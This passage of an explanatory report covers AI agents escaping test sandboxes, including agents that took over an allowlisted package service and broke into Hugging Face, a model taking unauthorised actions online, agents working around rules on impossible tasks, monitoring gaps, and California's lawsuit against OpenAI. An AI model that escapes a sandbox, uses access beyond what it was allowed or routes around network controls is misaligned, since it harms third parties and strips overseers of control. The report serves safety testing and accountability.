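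The same attempt might have made OpenAI's sandbox look secure, because direct connections were blocked. A tester would also have needed to check whether the package service could be made to forward a request. Anthropic recommends having the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox with no internet access. If the model fails, that is useful evidence that the sandbox is secure but not proof, since a later model may find a flaw that an earlier one missed.

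Anthropic recommends telling the model "You should not access the internet" rather than claiming that it has no access. If the claim is false, the model may treat real systems as part of the exercise. Testers should confirm that each task can be solved, because agents given impossible tasks often look for a way around the rules.

OpenAI removed the package service from its research environment and is adding two independent layers of network isolation for risky work, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. Other controls are supposed to stop an agent from changing its own network rules. OpenAI is also developing tools that use its models to test these limits regularly.

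Companies that never run hacking tests can have the same weakness. GitLab (2026), which sells software development tools, points out that build servers, hosted sandboxes and tool servers often run code behind a similar allowlist. An agent that takes over an approved package service can reach whatever that service can reach.

An ordinary office agent is much less likely to try to compromise infrastructure than the agents in these incidents, which were instructed to attack computers and ran without the usual safeguards. OpenAI found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Anthropic also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

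Verification also can't help when an operator opens the connection on purpose. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers gave it access. Before any test that needs the internet, Anthropic wants to establish whether the testers can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.

### California's suit against OpenAI

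California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face incident. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public, and calls it a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

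California's suit against OpenAI alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The suit also calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Bonta described the hack as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

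OpenAI has confirmed that its agents broke into Hugging Face and that its monitoring of models' reasoning did not cover the tests involved. It also acknowledges that some early signs should have led to a faster response. The claims that OpenAI acted knowingly, deceived the public and created a public nuisance are allegations.

The published evidence is mixed on whether the attack was foreseeable. Agents had already reached the internet through the package service in May, and OpenAI resumed testing in July after finding that the agents had taken control of the service. But the July escape used a different, previously unknown flaw, and OpenAI says the leaders handling the earlier incident did not know about the message board.

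OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. The disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google suggest that the problem is widespread, but they don't show whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate.
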